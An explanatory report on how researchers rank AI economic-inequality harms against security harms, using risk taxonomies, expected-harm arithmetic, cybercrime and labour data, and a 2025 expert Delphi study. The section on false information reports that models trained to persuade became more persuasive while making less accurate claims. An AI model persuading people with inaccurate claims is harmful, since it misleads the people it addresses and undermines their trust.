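# Economic Inequality and Security Harms from AI: How Researchers Compare Their Severity and Timing

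## The harms being compared and the terms used to rank them

Artificial intelligence (AI) can put people out of work, help attackers, spread false information and weaken governments. No one has the money or staff to work equally hard on all of these, so researchers, forecasters, companies, governments and funders rank them by how bad they would be, how likely they are and when they would happen. The rankings often differ, partly because people disagree about AI itself. But two people who agree on every fact about AI can still rank the harms in opposite orders if one looks five years ahead and the other twenty, or if one counts deaths and the other counts income.

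Economic inequality harms are the losses of jobs, wages or job quality that AI causes, and gains from AI that go mainly to those who own or control it. If an insurer automates its claims desk, for example, the clerks may move to worse-paid work while the savings go to shareholders. Security harms come from people using AI in cyberattacks, weapons development or other attacks, or from AI carrying out such attacks itself. A criminal who cannot program might have a model write malware. Many security harms involve misuse, meaning that people deliberately use AI to harm others, but misuse also includes fraud, such as a phone call that uses a clone of a relative's voice to ask for money.

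Information harms are false or manipulative content that AI generates or helps spread, and the resulting loss of trust. For example, a faked recording of a candidate does damage when voters believe it, and again if it later leads them to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Destabilisation is the weakening of political order within or between states, up to and including conflict or authoritarian takeover. An example would be a government using AI surveillance to find and jail its opponents before they could organise.

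These groups overlap. The faked recording is both misuse and an information harm, and if the losing side then rejects the election result, it also contributes to destabilisation. Power concentration, the AI-driven gathering of wealth and control in a few hands, could count as economic inequality because it involves wealth, or as destabilisation because it involves control. Anyone ranking the harms has to choose a group for such cases, and that choice affects the ranking.

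### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Several later studies take their categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database first released in August 2024 by a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team searched for existing frameworks for classifying AI risks, copied out every risk they found, and revised their own scheme until every risk fit. The first release had about 770 risks from 43 frameworks. The journal version, published in 2026 under the same title, has 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

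The scheme has seven broad domains, divided into 24 narrower categories. Many of these categories, such as privacy, toxic content and environmental harm, fall outside the four groups above. The rest correspond roughly to the four groups, as shown below. The percentages are the share of the 65 documents used for the database's 2025 edition that mention each category.

| Group | Nearest categories in the Repository |
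| --- | --- |
| Economic inequality harms | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality (41%); power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits (41%); economic and cultural devaluation of human effort (35%) |
| Security harms and misuse | Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm (57%); fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (40%); AI possessing dangerous capabilities (25%) |
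| Information harms | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (51%); false or misleading information (37%); pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality (16%) |
| Destabilisation | No category of its own |

The percentages measure how often authors mention a subject, which is a poor guide to how bad it would be. The empty last row matters more, because the Repository includes political destabilisation only as a consequence of other things, such as propaganda or concentrated power. A study that uses the 24 categories therefore cannot rank it directly.

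Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. AI-generated disinformation, for example, fits both the misinformation domain and the one for malicious actors, and they filed each such risk under the single category that seemed most relevant. Studies that use the list have the same overlap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues had 272 experts rate the categories in a Delphi study, an anonymous survey with several rounds in which experts see each other's answers and may revise their own. The experts rated "weapons and cyberattacks" separately from "dangerous capabilities". A harm belongs in the first category if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and in the second if it could equally come from misuse, from an AI system with the wrong goals or from an accident. Saeri and colleagues grant that an AI system that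 helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly fits both. Security harms thus get two entries where a different taxonomy might have given them one, so the number of top five places they take depends partly on how the list divides the subject.

The Repository also has a "timing" field, which records whether a risk arises before or after developers deploy a system. The field gives no years, and the Repository contains no estimates of severity or likelihood. Researchers have used its categories to sort other material. Simon Mylius used an earlier version with 23 categories to sort the entries of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and abuses. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), the MIT team sorted more than 1,000 governance documents partly by the risks they cover.

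### Severity, likelihood and time

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, measured on a stated scale. Saeri and colleagues used five levels, with the top level, "catastrophic", starting at 1 million deaths, 100 billion dollars of financial loss or civilisation-scale intangible harm. This kind of cut-off is a catastrophic threshold. It differs between studies, companies and laws, so "catastrophic" may refer to very different events in two documents. It is also hard to put deaths, money and democracy on one scale. Saeri and colleagues concede that authoritarian lock-in, which is in the same top level as 1 million deaths, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

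Likelihood is the probability that a harm of a given severity happens within a stated period, called the horizon, such as two, five or thirty years. A "10% chance of an AI cyberattack" is close to meaningless without the size of the attack and the horizon. Likelihood also depends on what people do in the meantime, so Saeri and colleagues asked for estimates under two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments keep up their existing practices but take no further measures against AI risks. The other scenario includes practical, affordable measures.

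Harm can be sudden, arriving in one event, or gradual, building up over years, and the same kind of harm can take either form. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists a framework by Chin that treats sudden and gradual loss of control over AI as separate risks. Economic inequality harms are mostly gradual. Security harms can be sudden, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, or gradual, such as a steady rise in small frauds.

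Reversibility is how fully and how quickly people can undo a harm, and what resources that takes. Some severity scales include it. The British health service's scale puts irreversible health effects in its highest level, together with death. In other rankings, reversibility appears only in the comments. One expert in the Delphi study, for example, wrote that power centralization creates "self-reinforcing dynamics that are difficult to reverse". A harm that nobody can undo causes damage every year, so a severity figure that covers only the event itself will be too low.

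Expected harm combines these quantities. It is severity multiplied by likelihood, summed over the possible outcomes:

E = p₁·s₁ + p₂·s₂ + … + pₙ·sₙ

Here each s is the severity of one possible outcome and each p is its probability within the horizon. If a technology has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 50 and a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, its expected harm is 5 + 10 = 15, most of which comes from the rarer outcome. Many people who write about AI risk have a similar definition in mind, but few state it. Slattery and colleagues found an explicit definition of risk in only eight of 65 documents, and six of those eight combined the likelihood of an event with its consequences.

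The formula treats a certain loss of 1 and a 1% chance of losing 100 as equal. Someone who thinks society could absorb the first loss but might not recover from the second will want to give large losses extra weight, which the formula doesn't do unless the severity scale already includes that weight.

### How the horizon changes the order

A hypothetical example shows the role of time. Harm A is sudden. It has a 2% chance of occurring each year and causes 100 units of damage when it occurs. Harm B is gradual and certain, causing 0.5 units of damage in the first year, 1 in the second, 1.5 in the third and so on. After T years, the expected total damage is 2·T for A and 0.25·T·(T + 1) for B.

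| Horizon | Expected total, harm A | Total, harm B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 years | 10 | 7.5 |
| 7 years | 14 | 14 |
| 10 years | 20 | 27.5 |
| 20 years | 40 | 105 |

A is the larger harm at five years, the two are equal at seven, and B is far larger at twenty, even though the harms themselves are the same in every row.

Other ways of ranking give the same order in every row. Ranking by worst single event puts A first, since B causes only 10 units of harm even in its twentieth year. Ranking by the most likely course of events puts B first, because A most likely causes no harm over these periods. The chance that A has not struck is 90% after five years and still 67% after twenty.

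The result depends heavily on the assumption that B keeps growing. If new jobs or public policy hold B at 2 units a year from the fourth year on, B's total stays 3 units behind A's at every later horizon. People who rank a gradual harm differently are therefore often disagreeing about whether it levels off. The table's assumption that A can occur more than once matters much less. If A can occur only once, its expected total at twenty years falls from 40 to about 33, and B overtakes it in year seven instead of year eight.

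### Risk matrices

Organisations that lack figures of this kind often use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, each divided into a few steps such as "very low" to "very high". Each cell has a priority, usually shown by a colour. In many versions the steps are also numbered, and the user multiplies the two numbers to get a risk score.

Multiplying the scores does not give expected harm, although the formula looks similar, because the scores are ordinal. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains that ratios are meaningful on a ratio scale, such as weight or probability, where 10 kilograms is twice 5. An ordinal scale, such as school grades, gives only an order, so severity 4 need not be twice severity 2. The numbers stand in for labels, and multiplying them has no defined meaning.

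The numbers assigned to likelihood and severity labels can determine which risk ranks first. Krisper lists several sets of numbers for the same five labels, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Under the first set, a risk with very low likelihood and very high severity scores 5 (1 × 5), while one with medium likelihood and low severity scores 6 (3 × 2). Under the second set, the same risks score 16 (1 × 16) and 8 (4 × 2), so their order reverses even though their labels haven't changed.

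Matrices can also get the order wrong when the true quantities are known. Krisper retells an example about fuel leaks under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the top frequency rating, but the one-ounce spill is rated negligible in severity, so the ten-pound leak gets higher priority. Yet the one-ounce leak totals 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other. In this example, the matrix underrates a harm that is small each time but never stops.

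*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, by the risk analyst Tony Cox (2008), showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. They can do worse than chance when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that worse events are rarer. In Cox's example, both scales run from 0 to 1, with the line between "low" and "high" at 0.5, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. An event with severity 0.6 then has frequency 0.15 and a true risk (frequency times severity) of 0.09, but the matrix labels it medium because its severity is high. An event with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35 and a greater true risk of 0.14, but the matrix labels it low.

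How often such reversals happen in practice is less clear. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a risk matrix on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. Some risks in the matrix's "low" band were 1,000 times larger than others, but none of the twelve infections was in the wrong order between bands. A reversal appeared only when they added artificial data points that fitted the same trend. They concluded that matrices may inform a decision but should not determine it.

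AI harms plausibly have the same negative correlation, with frequent small frauds at one end and rare attacks with weapons of mass destruction at the other. Vatanpour and colleagues also quote the limitation that users of a matrix cannot add risks up, because it does not define how many low risks equal a medium one. This makes it unclear which cell should hold a gradual harm, such as a small pay cut for each of ten million people.

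### What the standards ask for

Writers on AI risk often cite ISO 31000, the general risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization, on how to set priorities. Its clauses on risk analysis and evaluation tell organisations to consider the likelihood of events, the nature and size of their consequences, the connections between them, "time-related factors and volatility", and how well existing controls work (ISO, 2018). Organisations then compare the result with criteria based on their own values and objectives. These clauses are looser than the description by Saeri and colleagues, who say the standard advises organisations to prioritise by likelihood-weighted impact and to spend effort in proportion to expected harm. The clauses don't require organisations to multiply likelihood by impact or use a particular time horizon, so two organisations could follow them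 carefully and reach opposite rankings. The 2018 edition is still current, though a committee is working on a draft of its successor.

The second document is the voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which is close to expected harm. The highest risks get the most urgent attention. If significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, NIST says development and deployment should stop until people can manage the risk. Each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. In the more detailed part of the framework, priority depends on impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods", so a severe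 harm that nobody knows how to reduce may rank below a milder one that is easy to remedy.

NIST wrote this framework for organisations that assess particular AI systems in particular settings. It suits a hospital assessing a diagnostic tool better than a government weighing falling wages across an economy against the chance of a cyberattack, because the fall in wages may not come from any single system. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and a revised version is in progress.

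## Harms recorded so far: cybercrime, jobs, wages and false information

By late 2026 there were enough measurements to test some of the rankings. Most of these measurements record how much harm has occurred without showing how much of it AI caused. American statistics on reported cybercrime and employment are fairly good, but AI's role in both is still disputed.

### Cybercrime

Victims reported $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, in about a million complaints. Experts used IC3's loss figures to forecast future losses for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

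| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Change on the year before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | about $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from SecurityWeek's *Cybercrime Losses Exceeded $10 Billion in 2022*. The 2023 figure is calculated from the 33% rise reported in Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025).

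Reported losses had roughly tripled before most criminals could have used a chatbot, so AI may not explain why they doubled in the three years after 2022. The fastest growth in the table came in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only on 30 November of that year. SecurityWeek gives a five-year total of $27.6 billion up to 2022, which leaves an average of about $3.5 billion a year for 2018 to 2020.

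Most of the 2025 losses, more than $17.7 billion, came from cyber-enabled fraud, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Ransomware, where attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, accounted for only about $32 million, though in past reports IC3 has left lost business and repair costs out of that figure. The series therefore mainly measures fraud and is a poor guide to the cost of attacks on hospitals or power companies.

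IC3's 2025 report was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. It tagged 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses. According to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*, analysts applied the tag only when the person complaining mentioned AI. The count therefore leaves out victims who didn't notice the AI. Tagged losses made up 7% of losses from investment fraud, where scammers use fake videos of celebrities and executives, but 1% of losses from business email compromise, where a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. Part of the difference may be that a fluent email gives its reader no clue that a chatbot wrote it.

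The tag can also overstate AI's role. Someone who lost their savings to a fake AI trading program would probably mention AI, whether or not the fraudster used any. And a criminal who did use AI might have taken the same money with an ordinary script. The $893 million is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the losses that AI has added. Losses have also grown for other reasons. The FBI attributes much of the $7.2 billion lost to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025 to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to work in scam compounds.

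Officials have warned about AI-assisted cyberattacks but have given few figures. On 5 December 2026 the FBI said that since at least October attackers had used AI in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The FBI named no victims or perpetrators, as Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The same week, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. These statements are good evidence that such attacks are happening, but they don't show how much damage AI has added. Weeks earlier, outages had hit Microsoft platforms and several federal agencies' systems, and officials attributed most of them to technical faults.

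### Jobs

Most labour-market studies start from exposure, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks AI could do or speed up. On one widely used measure, a task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts as half a task if the model would need extra software. A high score does not mean any employer has used AI.

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for about one in six American workers. It compares people of similar age in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and the researchers have since extended the data to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations is now 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers have no comparable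 gap, and there is no widespread job loss across the economy. Employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed.

The 19% gap is the drop in employment in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones, not the share of jobs lost. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). So nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. If some graduates who would have become junior programmers took jobs there instead, they lowered employment in the first group and raised it in the second, and the gap overstates how many young people are out of work.

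The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms, and when they adjust for remote work or exposure to rising interest rates. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The researchers call their results descriptive and say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

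Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data and then asked whether it was new. For 21 states they calculated a triple difference in the logarithm of employment:

R = (young, exposed − young, other) − (older, exposed − older, other)

Each term is the change from a base year spanning 2021 and 2022 to the end of 2025. For workers aged 22 to 24, the change was −0.143 in exposed industries and +0.082 in other industries, a difference of −0.225. The same difference for workers aged 35 to 44 was about −0.047. Subtracting it from the younger group's difference gives −0.178, or a relative fall of about 16%.

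They then ran the calculation on the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, and got −0.168 and −0.193. No employer had generative AI in either period. Young people in these industries apparently fare worse when employers cut back for other reasons, so the recent fall is much weaker evidence of harm from AI than it first appears. AI could still be a cause, because the recent fall came without a recession and lies outside the usual range for periods without one. Exposed employment also shrank for older workers in the earlier episodes, whereas this time the estimate for them is slightly positive, though imprecise. A second source, the monthly household survey, gives −0.127, but this shrinks to −0.020 when Meng and Chen weight the data differently.

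Exposure studies cannot show whether the employers that stopped hiring are the ones using AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) addresses this by linking a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered eleven exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and office clerks. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in outcomes for workers and workplaces that took up chatbots with changes for similar ones that didn't. The estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects above 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had also fallen in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than elsewhere.

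This is the strongest null result, but the records stop in December 2024, before AI agents that carry out long tasks were in wide use. The comparison would also miss any effect shared by adopters and non-adopters, for example if non-adopters hired fewer juniors because they expected to adopt AI soon.

Evidence on junior workers from other countries is more mixed. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, used 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They inferred AI adoption from job advertisements, then compared foreign affiliates of adopting companies with similar affiliates of other firms. The junior share of the workforce fell at the adopters' affiliates, but mainly because they added senior staff. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hires of young people had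 fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Contract terminations had also fallen, and total employment did not differ significantly between heavy users of AI and other firms. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites one American study, by Johnston and Makridis, that links exposure to higher employment at the sector level.

Studies of the wider labour market have found little effect from AI so far. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab reported in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure had stayed steady since ChatGPT's release. Their October 2026 analysis still found no clear sign of an effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and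 Wu (2026) examined the summer of 2026, when they thought an effect on new graduates might first be large enough to detect. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but were not actively looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate had not risen significantly from earlier summers either.

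Workers' own reports are consistent with this. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9% credited AI with a promotion or advancement. The 3% is fewer than 40 people, and they may not know why their employer let them go. The question also leaves out graduates who were never hired, so it doesn't capture the effect that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured.

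### Wages and wealth

Evidence that young people get fewer openings does not yet show that AI has widened inequality, which depends on who gained as well as who lost. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, compared pay in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude models to do. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in highly exposed occupations and no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers, with no significant effect on top earners.

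They estimate the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7% of a salary of roughly $72,000, so the 6.7% figure seems to refer to the level of pay. A 6.7% cut in the growth rate of pay would come to far less.

If they are right, AI is already widening wage inequality in the United States, but there are reasons for doubt. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay in Denmark, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in American base pay. Low-paid Americans had also received unusually large raises during the labour shortage after the pandemic, so their pay growth was likely to slow after 2023 anyway. Adjusting for the year does not correct for this, because it removes only changes that all occupations share. A loss of nearly a quarter for service workers is also so large that other wage data should show it clearly.

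AI can make shareholders richer without changing anyone's pay. According to the Federal Reserve's accounts of household wealth, the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of all shares and mutual funds, so gains in AI companies' share prices go mostly to people who were already wealthy. But share prices are a poor measure of lasting inequality, because they depend on expected profits, interest rates and investors' mood, and can fall quickly. A crash in AI shares would narrow measured wealth inequality while leaving poorer households no better off, and perhaps worse off if employers then cut jobs.

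### False information

Experiments can directly measure how false content changes people's opinions. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues gave more than 8,000 Americans articles from real covert propaganda campaigns, or articles making the same claims written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Among people who had read no article on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. Since GPT-3 persuaded slightly fewer readers than the human propagandists, the extra harm from using it would have come from lower cost and greater volume.

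Conversation gives a model more opportunities to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and the techniques that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Participants in such experiments agree to take part and pay attention, but voters scrolling through a feed may not.

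Barari, Lucas and Munger found that a deepfake video (a realistic fake) of a political scandal fooled people about as often as the same made-up story in text or audio (*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, 2025). Schiff, Schiff and Bueno studied what happens when politicians dismiss true stories as fake (*The Liar's Dividend*, 2024). Across experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, the tactic won back some support when the scandal had appeared in text, but generally not when there was video.

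Nobody has shown that AI-generated falsehoods changed the result of a national election. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content around the British, French and European elections of 2024, but no evidence that they changed the results. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) judged that half of the cases had no deceptive intent, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Both studies are weak tests of small effects. Counting viral posts does not measure votes, and a shift of half a percentage point could decide a close race yet be impossible to distinguish from other influences on voters.

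### Why inequality is harder to attribute than an attack

The harm due to AI is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For a theft, the outcome without AI is often easy to imagine because there is a victim, a date and a sum of money, and investigators may recover the attacker's tools. Doubts remain about whether the thief would have succeeded anyway, but they concern a single event.

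Inequality rises through millions of decisions about pay, hiring and investment rather than a single event, and a manager who leaves a post vacant may not know how much AI had to do with it. Researchers cannot observe the American economy of 2026 without AI, so they compare workers or firms that are more exposed to AI with those that are less exposed. This works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without AI and if AI does not affect the less exposed group. The first condition is doubtful because, when ChatGPT appeared, the US Federal Reserve was raising interest rates sharply and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The second is doubtful because workers pushed out of exposed jobs may compete for less exposed ones and lower pay there, which would hide part of the harm.

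Small effects are another difficulty, because they add up to a lot of money in a large economy. Americans earn more than $12 trillion a year in wages and salaries. If AI had lowered that by 1%, a drop too small for the Danish study to rule out, the loss would exceed $120 billion, about six times all the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2025. There is no good evidence that this has happened, and AI could as easily have raised wages by 1%. But a null result in a careful study does not rule out a gradual harm larger than any security harm recorded so far.

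The record is misleading about rare attacks for a different reason. Like harm A in the earlier example, rare attacks will probably not occur in the first few years, so the absence of a catastrophic AI attack to date is not enough to determine how high such an attack should rank.

### What incident databases miss

Researchers sometimes use incident databases to see which AI harms are most common. Each entry in the AI Incident Database must describe an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm, and the editors rely mostly on news reports. A deepfake of a politician, which has a date, a target and news coverage, is therefore easier to record than a slow fall in starting salaries, which lacks all three.

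Hiring is the clearest case of a harm that is hard to record. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right, the main effect of AI on young workers so far has been jobs that employers never offered, which news reports cannot document one by one. Official statistics also have trouble counting them. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tracks AI-related job loss through unemployment insurance claims, but a graduate who has never worked generally cannot make a claim.

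Counting entries adds to the bias, because a single entry can record either one embarrassing chatbot reply or a fraud that costs millions. A pay cut spread over 5.8 million workers may produce no entry, or one if a newspaper covers a study of it. A ranking by number of entries will therefore place deepfakes and chatbot failures above lost wages, even if the lost wages are far larger.

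## The 2025 Delphi study: 272 experts rate 24 risks

Experts can rate gradual harms that incident databases miss and attacks that haven't happened yet, but the results depend on their judgment. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues had a panel rate all 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository on one severity scale. Security harms scored slightly higher than power concentration, and inequality and unemployment scored lower. The differences are small, though, and the scale suits attacks much better than lost wages.

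### How the study worked

The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries. In September 2025 they gave their first ratings and could add written reasons. In October and November they saw the panel's combined answers, other members' anonymous comments and AI-generated summaries of those comments, and could change their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

Panellists needed either at least two years in a relevant role, for example at an AI laboratory, a think tank or a university centre for AI governance, or three substantive publications on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through a public sign-up form or targeted outreach. Of those who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies. Commonwealth Bank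 of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the data or the analysis.

Panellists rated only the risks they said they had expertise in. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five severity levels according to how likely they thought each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030. They did this once for business as usual and once for a future with "pragmatic mitigations". Saeri and colleagues chose five years because a shorter horizon might have tied the answers too closely to existing AI systems, while ten or fifteen years would have added a lot of uncertainty.

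MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a web page by the research group behind the study, explains how the points become a score. Suppose an expert puts 20 points on negligible harm (level 1), 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic (level 5). The mean severity is then:

0.20·1 + 0.30·2 + 0.30·3 + 0.15·4 + 0.05·5 = 2.55

The probability of catastrophe is the share of points on the top level, here 5%. The study averages both figures over everyone who rated the risk, so a result of 21.5% means that experts put an average of 21.5 of their 100 points on catastrophe. It does not mean that 21.5% of them predicted one, although the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*, an online chart of the results, describes the figure as the percentage "who chose" catastrophic.

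### Results under business as usual

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity. The study's own name for power concentration is "power centralization".

| Risk | Panellists claiming expertise | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
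| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Power concentration | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

The five risks have nearly the same mean severity. First and fifth place are 0.05 apart, a gap that would close if the experts on false information each moved 5 of their 100 points up by one level. The probabilities of catastrophe are further apart, but any figure between 16.9% and 18.1% lies inside all five confidence intervals. Although the intervals overlap, a rough calculation from their widths suggests that the 8.7-point gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is probably real. The gaps among the other four could easily be due to chance.

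The order also depends on whether the risks are ranked by probability of catastrophe or by mean severity. PPC Land reports a 17% probability of catastrophe for environmental harm. The paper's figures imply about the same for AI misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with people's. Both risks rank above false information on this measure, but neither is in the top five by mean severity.

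This can happen because each level is one point above the last on the severity scale, but the financial losses are a hundred times larger, or a thousand times larger between severe and catastrophic. If one risk has an 80% chance of substantial harm and a 20% chance of catastrophe, its mean severity is 3.4. A risk with a 50% chance of substantial harm and a 50% chance of severe harm has a mean of 3.5, so it ranks higher. But catastrophic losses start at $100 billion and severe ones stop at $10 billion, so the expected loss is at least $20 billion for the first risk and at most about $5 billion for the second. For comparing expected harm, the probability of catastrophe is probably the more useful column.

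Competitive dynamics is an odd entry because a race between AI developers harms people mainly through what it leads to, such as the release of unsafe systems. One panellist changed their scores after deciding that severe harms "can be traced back to bad competitive dynamics". Another gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it causes other harms. But a panellist gave the lack of transparency in AI systems a low score, reasoning that other categories already covered its consequences. The same cyberattack could therefore count towards several risks or only one, depending on how each expert treated causes.

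Inequality and unemployment ranked below the top five risks in mean severity. Saeri and colleagues show its business-as-usual probability of catastrophe only in a chart, but other figures in the paper give a range. The probability with mitigations is 11%, and experts expected mitigations to help with every risk. The largest reductions the paper lists were between 8 and 10 percentage points, and inequality and unemployment is not among them. Its business-as-usual probability should therefore be between 11% and about 19%, a range entirely below the figures for both security categories.

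The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The risks are not independent, and a single event could fall under several of them. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% likely. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for a combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one. They call 10% a reference level for comparison rather than an objective threshold, since small changes to the severity scale could push a risk across it.

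### What mitigation changes

In the scenario with practical, affordable mitigations, mean severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The table shows the probabilities of catastrophe. The figures for environmental harm under business as usual and for false information with mitigations come from PPC Land.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Approximate proportional fall |
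| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power concentration | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 29% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 45% |
| Inequality and unemployment | between 11% and about 19% | 11% | between 0% and about 42% |

Weapons and cyberattacks fall by 9 points to 12%, which cuts the security harms' lead to one point. Power concentration ends at 11%, as does the combined category of inequality and unemployment. If a government expects others to take reasonable precautions whatever it does, these figures give it little reason to rank cyberattacks above inequality.

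Saeri and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why the higher-rated risks fell more. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, or people may already be working on them. The difference may also be partly arithmetic, since a risk at 21% has further to fall than one at 12%. The study's design cannot separate these explanations.

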